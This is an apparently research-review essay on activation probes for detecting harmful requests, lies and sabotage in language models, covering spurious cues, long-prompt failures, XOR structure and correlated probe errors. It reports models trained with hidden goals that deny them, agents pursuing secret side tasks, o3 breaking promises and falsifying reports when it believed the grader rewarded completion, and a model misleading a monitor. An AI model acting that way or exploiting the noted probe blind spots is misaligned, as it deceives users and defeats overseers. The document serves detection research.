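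A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases, with no access to activations, was usually more than 95% accurate on the original datasets. High accuracy on those datasets is therefore no evidence that a probe detects harmfulness, although this result doesn't prove that the probes used the same cues as the classifier. In the terms of the worked example, the wording matched the label almost 100% of the time in training, so the training data could not make a probe rely on meaning rather than wording.

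When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether a prompt was harmful, the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time. The models can evidently distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, though perhaps only when asked. Probing a different layer or using a small neural network as the classifier didn't solve the problem.

### Gemini's probes and very long prompts

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe problems that arose when Google DeepMind prepared probes for everyday use. The probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in users' prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers trained most of them without long prompts, then tested them on requests hidden before, after or among the code of whole software projects. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

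| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention-trained, highest token | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Attention, highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
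| Attention, with long prompts in training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% |

The linear probe can miss nearly every attack in long prompts even if its weights are right, because it averages its score over all the tokens. A request of 100 tokens among 900,000 tokens of ordinary code moves the average about one nine-thousandth as far as it would alone. The correlation between attacks and higher average scores in short prompts therefore nearly disappears in long ones. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, still missed 88% of the attacks in long prompts. A deception probe that averages over a response has the same weakness when there is one false sentence in a long, otherwise honest report.

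Taking the highest token score instead of the average creates the opposite problem, false alarms on long prompts. Suppose each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others. A prompt with 900,000 harmless tokens then has a 59% chance of raising a false alarm. The probe in the third row missed no long attacks but flagged 44% of harmless long prompts. It also flagged 70% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, which makes its low miss rates elsewhere in the table less impressive.

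For their further experiments, Kramár and colleagues chose a compromise probe that takes a weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest average as its score. This reduces the effect of a single high-scoring token and keeps the rest of the prompt from diluting the signal from a short request. The probe handled long prompts well, although it had not been trained on any. Adding long prompts to the training data worked slightly better but made training 22 times as expensive.

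Neither repair did much to improve detection of attacks that develop over several turns, even though the training data contained examples of them, or of attacks that another model had rewritten as innocent-looking stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the prompts itself, missed 14% of the multi-turn attacks and 21% of the rewritten ones. Using the probe for most prompts and sending Flash only the 8% on which the probe's output was least certain gave a lower overall error than using either alone, though the error bars were wide. Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini.

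### Varied training data

Pooling training answers from several sources weakens the correlation between the label and any cue that differs between sources. In the worked example, suppose the researcher adds an equal number of answers from a second source, where the scenario is unrelated to intent. The scenario then matches the intent in 72.5% of the training answers instead of 95%, and the probe's later accuracy rises from 61% to 82%. Pooling does not weaken cues that all the sources share.

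*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found that pooling training data from different datasets greatly improved probes in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on one of five types of truth, such as facts, logic or fiction, worked well on the other four but were close to chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on two further datasets. In one, the model gave up its own answer to agree with a user. In the other, the prompt asked for dishonesty, so the researchers counted true statements as lies. A probe trained on that second dataset scored 0.28 on the ordinary types of truth because it had learned the opposite relation. A probe trained on all the data together did well on every dataset. This shows that one direction can work for all of them, but not how well the probe would do on a new kind of data, because it had seen every kind on which it was tested.

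Ying and colleagues also found what determines transfer between two datasets. If w₁ comes from one dataset and w₂ from the other, and Σ is here the covariance of all the test activations, they compute

w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ × w₂ᵀΣw₂)

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. It predicted AUROC with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine between the weights. In the worked example, the scores of the LDA probe and the probe that uses only a have a correlation of 0.82 in training and 0.53 later, although neither probe has changed. The measure can explain a failure but can't be used to predict one, because computing w₂ requires labels from the new dataset.

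Further training can also change the correlations. Probes for ordinary types of truth detected agreeable lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of Llama-70B and 0.62 in the version trained for chat. A developer who updates a model may therefore need to retrain its probes even if users' prompts stay the same.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to train probes on varied data, with 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of tasks. The probes were tested on a different kind of data, in which an AI agent does a task for a user while secretly pursuing another. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987. Some of these are more complex than a linear probe, but on the largest Qwen and Nemotron models, an average of linear probes from several layers came within 0.05 of the others. On Kimi K3, that average reached 0.89, against 0.98 for the best probe.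 Results were still improving at the full size of the dataset. However, the smaller training sets also drew equally from all 28 families, so the comparison shows that more examples help but doesn't isolate the effect of more variety.

Training on more varied data has not always helped. Cooney and colleagues retrained the Goldowsky-Dill probe on the more varied instructions that Natarajan and colleagues had written. Across 31 models, the median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81, with large gains for some models and large losses for others. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* reports that classifiers for correct and mistaken answers fail to transfer between tasks, and that mixing tasks or probes doesn't overcome this. When trained with an L1 penalty, which pushes most weights to zero, classifiers for different tasks used almost entirely different parts of the activation.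 This is weak evidence of separate representations, since an L1 penalty may choose arbitrarily among correlated features. Labels for mistaken answers also differ from labels for lies, because a model may not know it has made a mistake.

### Matched pairs and crossed labels

Matched pairs remove the correlation between the label and whatever both members of a pair share. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the same statement in both members, so topic, length and wording could not reveal the label. But the instruction still predicted the label every time. If b tracks the instruction, the last column of the worked example's table applies: the probe is 99% accurate on similar answers and 54% accurate once the instruction is uninformative. Matching the rest of the prompt more closely makes the probe less reliable if it leaves the instruction as the only thing to learn.

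*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) found evidence of this. Its test gives the model a persona that believes false things, which separates telling the truth from doing what the prompt asks. Most earlier probes had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94, but two trained on minimally different pairs failed, including one from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. A new probe, trained partly on examples where truth and compliance conflict, reached 0.976. It was also perfect on three further datasets built to expose such confusions, but this is less surprising because the researchers had designed its training data to remove them.

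A researcher can break a remaining correlation by crossing the label with the suspected cue, so that every combination appears equally often. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) does this for probes that detect whether a model is being tested. The usual training data contrast benchmark-style test questions with casual everyday requests, so a probe can score nearly 100% by detecting the format. The crossed data add casual test questions and benchmark-style everyday requests. Hollinsworth and colleagues apply the same idea to lies. They follow a truthful or deceptive answer with a question, such as whether the model answered accurately, and include both an honest and a deceptive reply to it. An earlier lie then no longer predicts whether the latest reply is a lie.

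In the worked example, crossing brings the match rate to 50% and the probe's later accuracy to the full 84%. Crossing works only for cues that someone has thought of and can vary independently. An instruction to lie, for example, is hard to separate from lying.

### Choosing the directions a probe may use

Selecting a subspace, as Yoo and Skapars do, leaves every correlation in the training data unchanged but prevents the probe from using those that lie along the discarded directions. In the worked example, a researcher who discards b gets a probe with 84% accuracy, even if the scenario matches the intent in every training answer. Selection is therefore attractive when nobody can produce the missing combinations, such as lies without a motive in the prompt.

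Knowing which components to discard is difficult. The judge can reject a component whose examples all concern sick leave, but it may miss a cue that the component's description omits. If the model stores intent and scenario along one shared direction, selecting components cannot separate them. Selection can also discard a feature, such as length, that the probe needs to cancel noise.

A transfer test can show whether a probe relies on a correlation only if the test data breaks that correlation. In *Rift*, probes trained on lies about one subject, such as geography, had an AUROC of 1.0 on lies about another, such as science. Changing the subject tested whether the probes relied on it, but all the lies came from the same prompt template, so a probe that recognised the template would have scored just as well. Testing for reliance on the template would require training on one format of deception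 and testing on another, which the researchers leave to future work.

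## What a probe's output says about intent

A probe may transfer well to new data and still detect something other than intent. An assistant that says "Sydney" to mislead a rival is also taking part in a contest, saying something false and contradicting its own belief. A probe could score the answer correctly by detecting any of these.

### Three structures behind one accurate probe

If a probe perfectly separates a set of lies from a set of honest answers, at least three arrangements inside the model could explain this.

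In one case, the model works out at some point that it is going to mislead the rival, and many later features copy that intent. Almost any group of features would then be enough for a probe, which should also work on kinds of lie that weren't in its training data. But the probe inherits any error in what the features copy, such as an early layer misclassifying a line of dialogue as a request to mislead. Reading more copies doesn't remove the error, as with information-limiting correlations.

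Alternatively, the features may represent only circumstances that accompany deception, such as role-play, false sentences or signs of a test. A probe that relies on them should fail when the circumstance is present without the intent to deceive, or the reverse.

Intent may also exist only in a combination of features. A lie is an assertion that differs from what the speaker believes, and a model could represent both its belief and its assertion without representing that they differ. A linear probe could then detect lies only in data where either the belief or the assertion hardly varies.

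Different answers to the question about Australia's capital help to tell these structures apart.

| Answer | False | Contradicts the model's belief | Meant to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sydney", to mislead a rival | yes | yes | yes |
| "Sydney", by mistake | yes | no | no |
| "Sydney", as a line in a play | yes | yes | no |
| "Parliament used to meet in Melbourne", to mislead a rival | no | no | yes |
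| "Canberra" | no | no | no |

A probe that detects intent should fire on the lie to the rival and on the remark about Melbourne. A probe that detects falsehood would fire on all three uses of "Sydney". A probe that detects conflict with belief would fire on the lie and on the line in the play. If a training set contains only lies to rivals and answers of "Canberra", all three probes give the same result on every example.

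### A lie as a mismatch between belief and assertion

Take the claim that Sydney is the capital. The model either believes it or doesn't, and either affirms it or denies it.

| Believes the claim | Affirms the claim | Lie |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no |
| 1 | 0 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | yes |
| 0 | 0 | no |

A model lies when it believes a claim or affirms it, but not both, a pattern called exclusive or (XOR). Suppose the four cases are equally common and a probe gives belief a weight of u and affirmation a weight of v. The lies score u and v, and the honest answers score 0 and u + v. Subtracting each honest score from each lie's score gives u, −v, v and −u. Each positive difference is matched by a negative one of the same size, so the probe's AUROC is 0.5 whatever the weights.

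A probe's accuracy can be misleading. With both weights at 1, a probe that flags every score below 2 catches all the lies but also wrongly flags half of the honest answers, so it is 75% accurate.

A linear probe can succeed if the model also computes almost any feature that depends on belief and affirmation jointly. For example, if a third feature is 1 when the model both believes and affirms the claim, then

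lie = believes + affirms − 2 × (believes and affirms)

Interpretability researchers have argued on an online forum about whether language models compute combinations of features, such as their XOR. One researcher thought it absurd that a model would make the XOR of arbitrary features readable, and ran an experiment to disprove the idea. The researcher took true and false statements about where cities are, with and without a "not", and put "Alice:" before half of them and "Bob:" before the rest. A linear probe on LLaMA-2-13B detected, with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy, whether exactly one of "begins with Alice" and "contains a negation" was true. The model has no obvious use for that fact. A test with the model's weights shuffled gave evidence against the idea that any large random network would do the same.

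Another researcher tried a similar test on a different model and reached only 75%, which a probe can achieve even if the model doesn't represent the XOR. The debate did not settle why the combinations are readable. One suggestion is that a model represents each feature slightly differently when the other is present, because the same components carry both. Another is that it computes many combinations early on in case later layers use them. It can't compute all of them, since making every XOR of 30 features linearly readable would take at least about 32,000 dimensions.

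The combinations also accounted for much less of the variation in the activations than the basic features did. A probe trained to detect belief will therefore mostly learn belief, even if a combination predicts the labels equally well. The same tendency is a problem for a probe trained to detect lying. If the model affirms every claim in the training data, disbelief and lying coincide, and the probe will rely mainly on disbelief. When the model instead denies claims, it lies about the ones it believes, so the probe gives honest denials higher lying scores than actual lies.

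A similar reversal occurs with negated sentences, whose truth depends on the XOR of the content and the word "not". *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) trained small neural networks to read the truth of statements from LLaMA 30b's activations. These probes were right about 81–83% of scientific statements, a subject they had not seen in training. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy was 37–41%. Probes that ignored the "not" would score about 18%, so these probes seem to have partly ignored it. Adding the original scientific statements and negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements to only 53–60%.

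Researchers can prevent this by varying both the earlier text and the reply, as Hollinsworth and colleagues do in most of their data with follow-up questions such as "Did you answer accurately?" "Yes" is a lie after a deceptive answer and "No" is a lie after an honest one, so the label is an XOR of the earlier answer and the reply. At test time, they often score the same transcript with each reply and take the difference. If an activation were just the sum of a part from the earlier text and a part from the reply, changing the reply would shift a linear score by the same amount in every transcript, and the difference could not show which reply was the lie. Linear probes did well in these tests, so the models probably do combine the reply with what came before.

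They might combine the two only to register that a reply is unexpected. On one group of tests, the model's own probabilities for the two replies separated lies from honest answers about as well as the most complex probe did, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.908 for the probe.

### Misleading truths

True but deceptive statements can test whether a probe needs a false sentence to detect deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) gives an example from an American court case. When Mr Bronston was asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, he answered that his company once had one. This was true, but it hid the fact that he had had one too.

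Berger wrote 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a false one and a misleading one that isn't false. When told to deceive without lying and shown two examples, Gemma-2-9B chose the misleading answer 74 times and Llama-3.1-8B 67 times, while Mistral-7B chose it only 22 times. Berger then trained linear probes on other true and false statements, presented either on their own or as answers to questions, and tested the probes on all three kinds of answer.

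| Model | Training statements | Lies flagged | Misleading truths flagged | Honest answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Alone | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama | After a question | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Gemma | Alone | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma | After a question | 80% | 64% | 5% |
| Mistral | Alone | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral | After a question | 65% | 82% | 19% |

The probes trained on single statements caught far fewer misleading truths than lies. Adding the question helped, and Berger suggests that false statements are easier to recognise as deceptive in a dialogue.

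I doubt these probes detect intent, because Berger wrote the answers and fed them to the models without any instruction to deceive.

Mistral's probe flagged 82% of the answers that were true but misleading, although Mistral could hardly choose such answers when asked to. Many of these answers don't address the question. For example, one reply to a question about what a hippopotamus eats is about the prey of African predators. A probe trained on the dialogues could learn to detect the poor fit between question and answer that accompanies deception, rather than the intent to deceive.

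### Acted lies and honest mistakes

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* covers lies told in character, using 15 personas such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. In its simpler test, the false answers follow a persona prompt and the true ones follow an ordinary assistant prompt, so a probe can succeed by detecting the persona. In the harder test, both answers follow the persona prompt. For Llama-3.3-70B, the AUROC of the probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained on instructed facts fell from 0.86 on the simpler test to 0.44 on the harder one. A probe based on the question "Did you lie?" fell from 0.90 to 0.33. A probe trained on honest and deceptive answers to the same prompts barely changed, going from 0.91 to 0.90.

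Another test separates truth from obedience. The model is told to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The probes rank two answers: "(13)", which is correct but breaks the rule, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. All but one of the earlier probes scored between 0.03 and 0.39, so they tended to rank the wrong answer as more truthful when it followed the rule. The exception scored 0.96, but it ranked answers backwards on other tests.

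Whether the probe succeeds depends on the property one wants to detect. When the model plays a flat-earther, the paper labels its claims as lies because they contradict what the model says as an ordinary assistant. This suits a developer who wants to keep falsehoods from users. But an actor's line isn't deceptive under the definition of intent, so a probe that flags it is wrong, and the same score of 0.98 would count against the probe.

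These tests leave out honest mistakes, because the researchers discarded questions that the ordinary assistant got wrong. Such questions would be useful because they separate lying from saying something false. A model that wrongly believes Sydney is Australia's capital is honest when it answers "Sydney", and it lies if it answers "Canberra" to mislead someone, even though that answer is correct. A probe that detects falsehood rather than lying would misclassify both answers.

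Apparently honest mistakes need checking too, because a model may hold the right answer internally and still give the wrong one. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) takes the success of truth probes as evidence that this happens. If so, a probe that fires on such a mistake may have found knowledge the model failed to use. But the probe could also fire because it detects falsehood, so a researcher would need to ask the model the same question in several other ways before choosing between these explanations.

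### One set of probes on four kinds of lie

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested whether a probe's success depends on the kind of lie. They trained probes on benchmark data plus 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a collection of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. They then tested them on four sets of lies:

- In Convincing Game, the model follows an instruction to convince the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human.
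- In Gender Secret, a model trained to keep the user's gender secret denies knowing it.
- In Harm-Pressure Choice, the model picks a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question on a dangerous subject.
- In Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report, the model denies knowing how to do something dangerous.

The table gives AUROCs for Mistral-Small-3.1-24B at layers 20% and 66% of the way through the model. For comparison, the last two columns show probes trained on half of each test set and tested on the other half. These probes use the activations after a follow-up question about deception.

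| Test set | Logistic regression, 20% | Logistic regression, 66% | Trained on the test set, 20% | Trained on the test set, 66% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gender Secret | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Harm-Pressure Choice | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The probe did best when the model was told to deceive. An AUROC of 0.13 means that it ranked a false denial of dangerous knowledge as more honest than a truthful answer in about 87% of comparisons. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents this kind of lie in the opposite way to a direct fabrication. But the probe may have learned to associate caution with honesty instead of detecting lies. This would produce the same reversal, because a false denial resembles the cautious refusals that models learn to give. The high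 scores in the last two columns don't show that a probe can detect lying either, because if the truthful answers admit the knowledge, a probe trained on this set could score well just by recognising denials.

More complex probes didn't fix the problem. A quadratic probe can use products of features, so it could in principle detect a mismatch, but it scored 0.16 and 0.12 on the false denials. It could have learned to detect the mismatch only if the training data required it. In Gemma-2-27B, the reversal was weaker, with an AUROC of 0.35 for logistic regression on the activations and 0.31 on a sparse autoencoder's latents.

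Moustafa and colleagues also trained separate probes on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and no single type worked best in every case. Training on omissions worked best for both harm-pressure sets at the deeper layer, perhaps because hiding knowledge is itself an omission. Training on all three together never worked best. They tested only two depths and did not check whether the differences between training sets were statistically significant.

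### Sabotage and lies that the text can't reveal

Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid the question of intent by looking for knowing falsehoods, which are statements that the model believes to be false. They accept any of three kinds of evidence for a belief:

- The conversation contains clear evidence for it, such as a tool's output.
- The model states it reliably once the pressure to say otherwise is gone.
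- The model's training required it to learn the fact.

The training data consists mostly of examples where the transcript itself shows that a statement is false. The aim was to find out whether probes trained on these examples could also detect lies that look exactly like honest answers.

The researchers first tested the probes on sabotage. AI agents carried out ordinary tasks in 14 scenarios, and some also had instructions to complete a hidden side task. After every action, the researchers inserted a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for, and scored a reply of "No" against a reply of "Yes". The probe had to distinguish steps taken after the side task began from earlier steps and from the steps of honest agents. Because the earlier steps came after the same hidden instruction, a probe that detected only the instruction would have flagged them too.

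On these scenarios, the best probes had an AUROC of 0.987, only slightly above the 0.977 of the best monitors that read the agents' actions but not their reasoning. On a second collection, BashArena, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. The difference was larger at a 1% false-alarm rate, where the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3. Hollinsworth and colleagues set the thresholds for that rate on the test data, so the false-alarm rate could be higher in use. On BashArena they had to ask specifically about a hidden side task, because vaguer questions caused false alarms in long episodes.

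This is good evidence that a probe can detect sabotage, but the agents were following instructions. The probe could succeed by detecting that an action isn't part of the user's task, even if its output carries no information about why the agent took it.

The tests of unverbalized deception come closer to measuring belief. In one, the researchers kept only the multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then gave a hint that changed some of its answers. In Qwen models with 9 billion parameters or more, the most complex probe, a small transformer, could tell almost perfectly whether an answer matched the model's original belief. In another test, models developed in China answered politically sensitive questions, and all four types of probe had AUROCs of at least 0.98 except on the smallest model. This test was easier because the researchers used only the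 answers that a judge model rated most clearly truthful or deceptive.

The strictest test used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Two of these models can give the same denial of the same goal, which is a lie only if the model has that goal. With the models' reasoning removed, a probe separated the lies from the true denials with an AUROC of 0.995. A monitor with access only to the text could not do this, so the probe was not relying only on the sentence or the scenario, at least in this case.

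The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, and 0.81 and 0.83 for two that hid the user's gender. Seven of the models came from Cooney and colleagues, whose own probes had done much worse on lies that models had been trained to tell. Hollinsworth and colleagues used a larger training set, which may explain much of the improvement. However, they kept only lies that a monitor could recognise from the model's reasoning, so the results may not hold for beliefs that never appear there.

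On another of Cooney and colleagues' models, trained to underperform at mathematics, the probe's AUROC was only 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the model didn't believe it had this goal when asked, so the probe was right not to fire. When the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour, the AUROC rose to 0.93. This supports their explanation, but if every miss counts as a case where the model didn't believe it was lying, no result could show that the probe had failed.

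A similar difficulty arose with the eighth model, which Hollinsworth and colleagues had themselves trained to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs. The probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to business customers at a 2% false-alarm rate. When the prompt described the user as a free customer, the model did not pursue this goal, and the probe flagged only 2% of its denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model adopts a different persona with free customers, one that "believes" the denial. A developer who questioned only that persona would find nothing, however good the probe was.

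### Whether there is a belief to detect

Levinstein and Herrmann raise the more basic objection that we have no independent way to measure what a model believes. Its answers may be false, and it has little behaviour besides text. Anything in the prompt may affect the answer, so no prompt is guaranteed to bring out the model's real view. Training a probe on true and false statements doesn't solve this, because the labels describe the world, not the model. The probe will learn whatever predicts the labels, which could be how often people state a claim.

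They reject several arguments that language models have no beliefs, and point out that a system may need to track the truth to do other things well. They consider whether a particular model tracks the truth to be largely an empirical question.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) answers the objection by asking a model about the same fact in several ways and counting its answer as a belief only if the answers are consistent. Larger models passed these checks more often. Consistent answers make it reasonable to speak of a belief, but they can't show that the model would keep it when a prompt assigns the model a role or tells it something false about itself. Cooney and colleagues therefore looked for the hidden belief in the models' reasoning and tested whether it carried over to new tasks. They found that most existing models trained to deceive didn't clearly believe the opposite of what they said.

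Even if we know what a model believes, we may not know its aim. Smith and colleagues compare levels of deception in animals. A stick insect misleads predators with its shape. A dog may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before. A poker player bluffs because of what the other player will think. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice probably resembles the dog, since it may have learned to respond to a name without aiming to make Alice believe anything.

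Smith and colleagues discuss a case that is harder to classify. A model was trained to summarise loan applications, with rewards that favoured certain nationalities and a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality. It learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically. This misleads the monitor, but the model may have planned it or may have just acquired a habit. To find out which, a researcher has to change what the model believes about its audience and see whether its behaviour changes. If the model was misleading the monitor on purpose, it would stop once it believed the monitor could see what it was hiding.

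Researchers can avoid this problem by testing only for knowing falsehoods, but such a test misses statements that are true but misleading, and it doesn't distinguish lying from acting. The Bird Labs result partly answers Levinstein and Herrmann's objection, because the researchers put the hidden goal into the model themselves and the probe's score tracked that goal. The result doesn't answer Smith and colleagues' objection, because a trained habit of denial could produce the same mismatch as a plan to deceive.

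### Pleasing the grader and serving the user

Goals are even harder to label. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model that tries to get high scores and one that tries to serve the user behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the user wants, so a researcher could not tell them apart from ordinary good answers.

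Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for reward-seeking by changing what a model believes. They made two copies of the model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards completing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents swap these preferences. The documents describe what each party wants but never show a model acting on it, so the copies can't imitate an example.

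The model needs to learn both the grader's preference and the users' preference. If it learns only that the grader likes a certain style of code, it may adopt the style because it infers that users like it too. Højmark and colleagues saw this happen in early experiments.

One experiment applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. An agent had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

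| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted, and the same was true when an agent could falsify a report. When the models chose between harmless coding styles, their preference for the grader over users, leadership or European law also tended to grow during training. Their preferences among the other three changed much less.

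To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained models to favour a known party and tested whether the method could identify that party. It usually could, but a model trained to favour users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that another organisation had trained to cheat on coding tasks. For one coding choice, its average shift towards the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. However, the growth over time comes from one training run of one model family, and training on the documents may change a model in other ways.

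This test measures behaviour by comparing rates across hundreds of responses. It can show that a model tends to side with the grader, but not why it gave one particular answer. A probe could in principle reveal the reason.

The probes that come closest to measuring intent look for awareness of a grader. Højmark and colleagues cite reports from Anthropic in which a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations found signs of this awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, steering against the representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. This is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy because it shows that the representation affects what the model does. But a model can be aware of a grader without trying to please it.

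Other probes decode plans. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a small neural network predicted an agent's next move on a map with 66% accuracy, but its accuracy for five moves ahead was at most 7%. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) uses a language model to describe the next sub-goal in words from the outputs of selected attention heads at a single token. Both methods recover what a model is about to do, but they would give the same reading whether the model fixes a bug to help the user or to satisfy the grader.

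The paired copies could supply better labels. The grader prefers one style of code in one copy and the opposite style in the other, so siding with the grader doesn't always mean writing the same code. A probe trained on both copies couldn't rely on the code's style alone. It would need a feature that combines the model's choice of style with its belief about the grader, which is another XOR. The probe should then be tested on a new pair of preferences.

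### When several probes agree

A developer who doubts one probe may run several and trust them when they agree. Suppose each of two probes misses 10% of lies. If their misses are independent, both miss only 1%. If the misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

where p is the share that each misses. At a correlation of 0.5 this is 5.5%, so out of 1,000 lies the pair misses 55 instead of 10.

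Adding more probes may not help much. Suppose the correlation arises because 5.3% of lies are of a kind that every probe misses, while each probe independently misses 5% of the others. One probe then still misses about 10% of lies, and two probes both miss about 5.5%. A third probe lowers the share that all of them miss only to about 5.3%, and adding more can't lower it below that.

Agreement between two probes is weaker evidence of a lie when their false alarms are correlated. If 1% of answers are lies, and a probe catches 90% of lies and flags 1% of honest answers, then a flagged answer has a 48% chance of being a lie. If a second, independent probe of the same quality also flags the answer, the chance rises to 99%. If the two probes' errors have a correlation of 0.5 on both lies and honest answers, the chance rises only to 63%.

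The available results suggest that deception probes often make the same errors. All six types of probe that Moustafa and colleagues transferred to the false denials of dangerous knowledge scored below 0.5 at both depths, so a majority vote would probably have been wrong too. The arithmetic test with square brackets misled nearly all the earlier probes, even though different research groups had built them from different data. In each case, the probes seem to have relied on the same circumstance.

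Agreement between probes can't show whether they read a copied intent or a shared circumstance, because either would make them agree. Disagreement can be more informative. Two probes disagreed almost completely on the medieval-peasant answers that Gupta and colleagues collected, which showed that they were reading different things. A developer who wants a second detector to catch lies that the first misses should measure how often the two miss the same lies, across several kinds of lies, and choose a pair that rarely does. A probe and a monitor that reads the model's reasoning may be a better pair than two probes. On the trained-in lies that Cooney and colleagues' probes failed to detect, such a monitor had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, although the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs.
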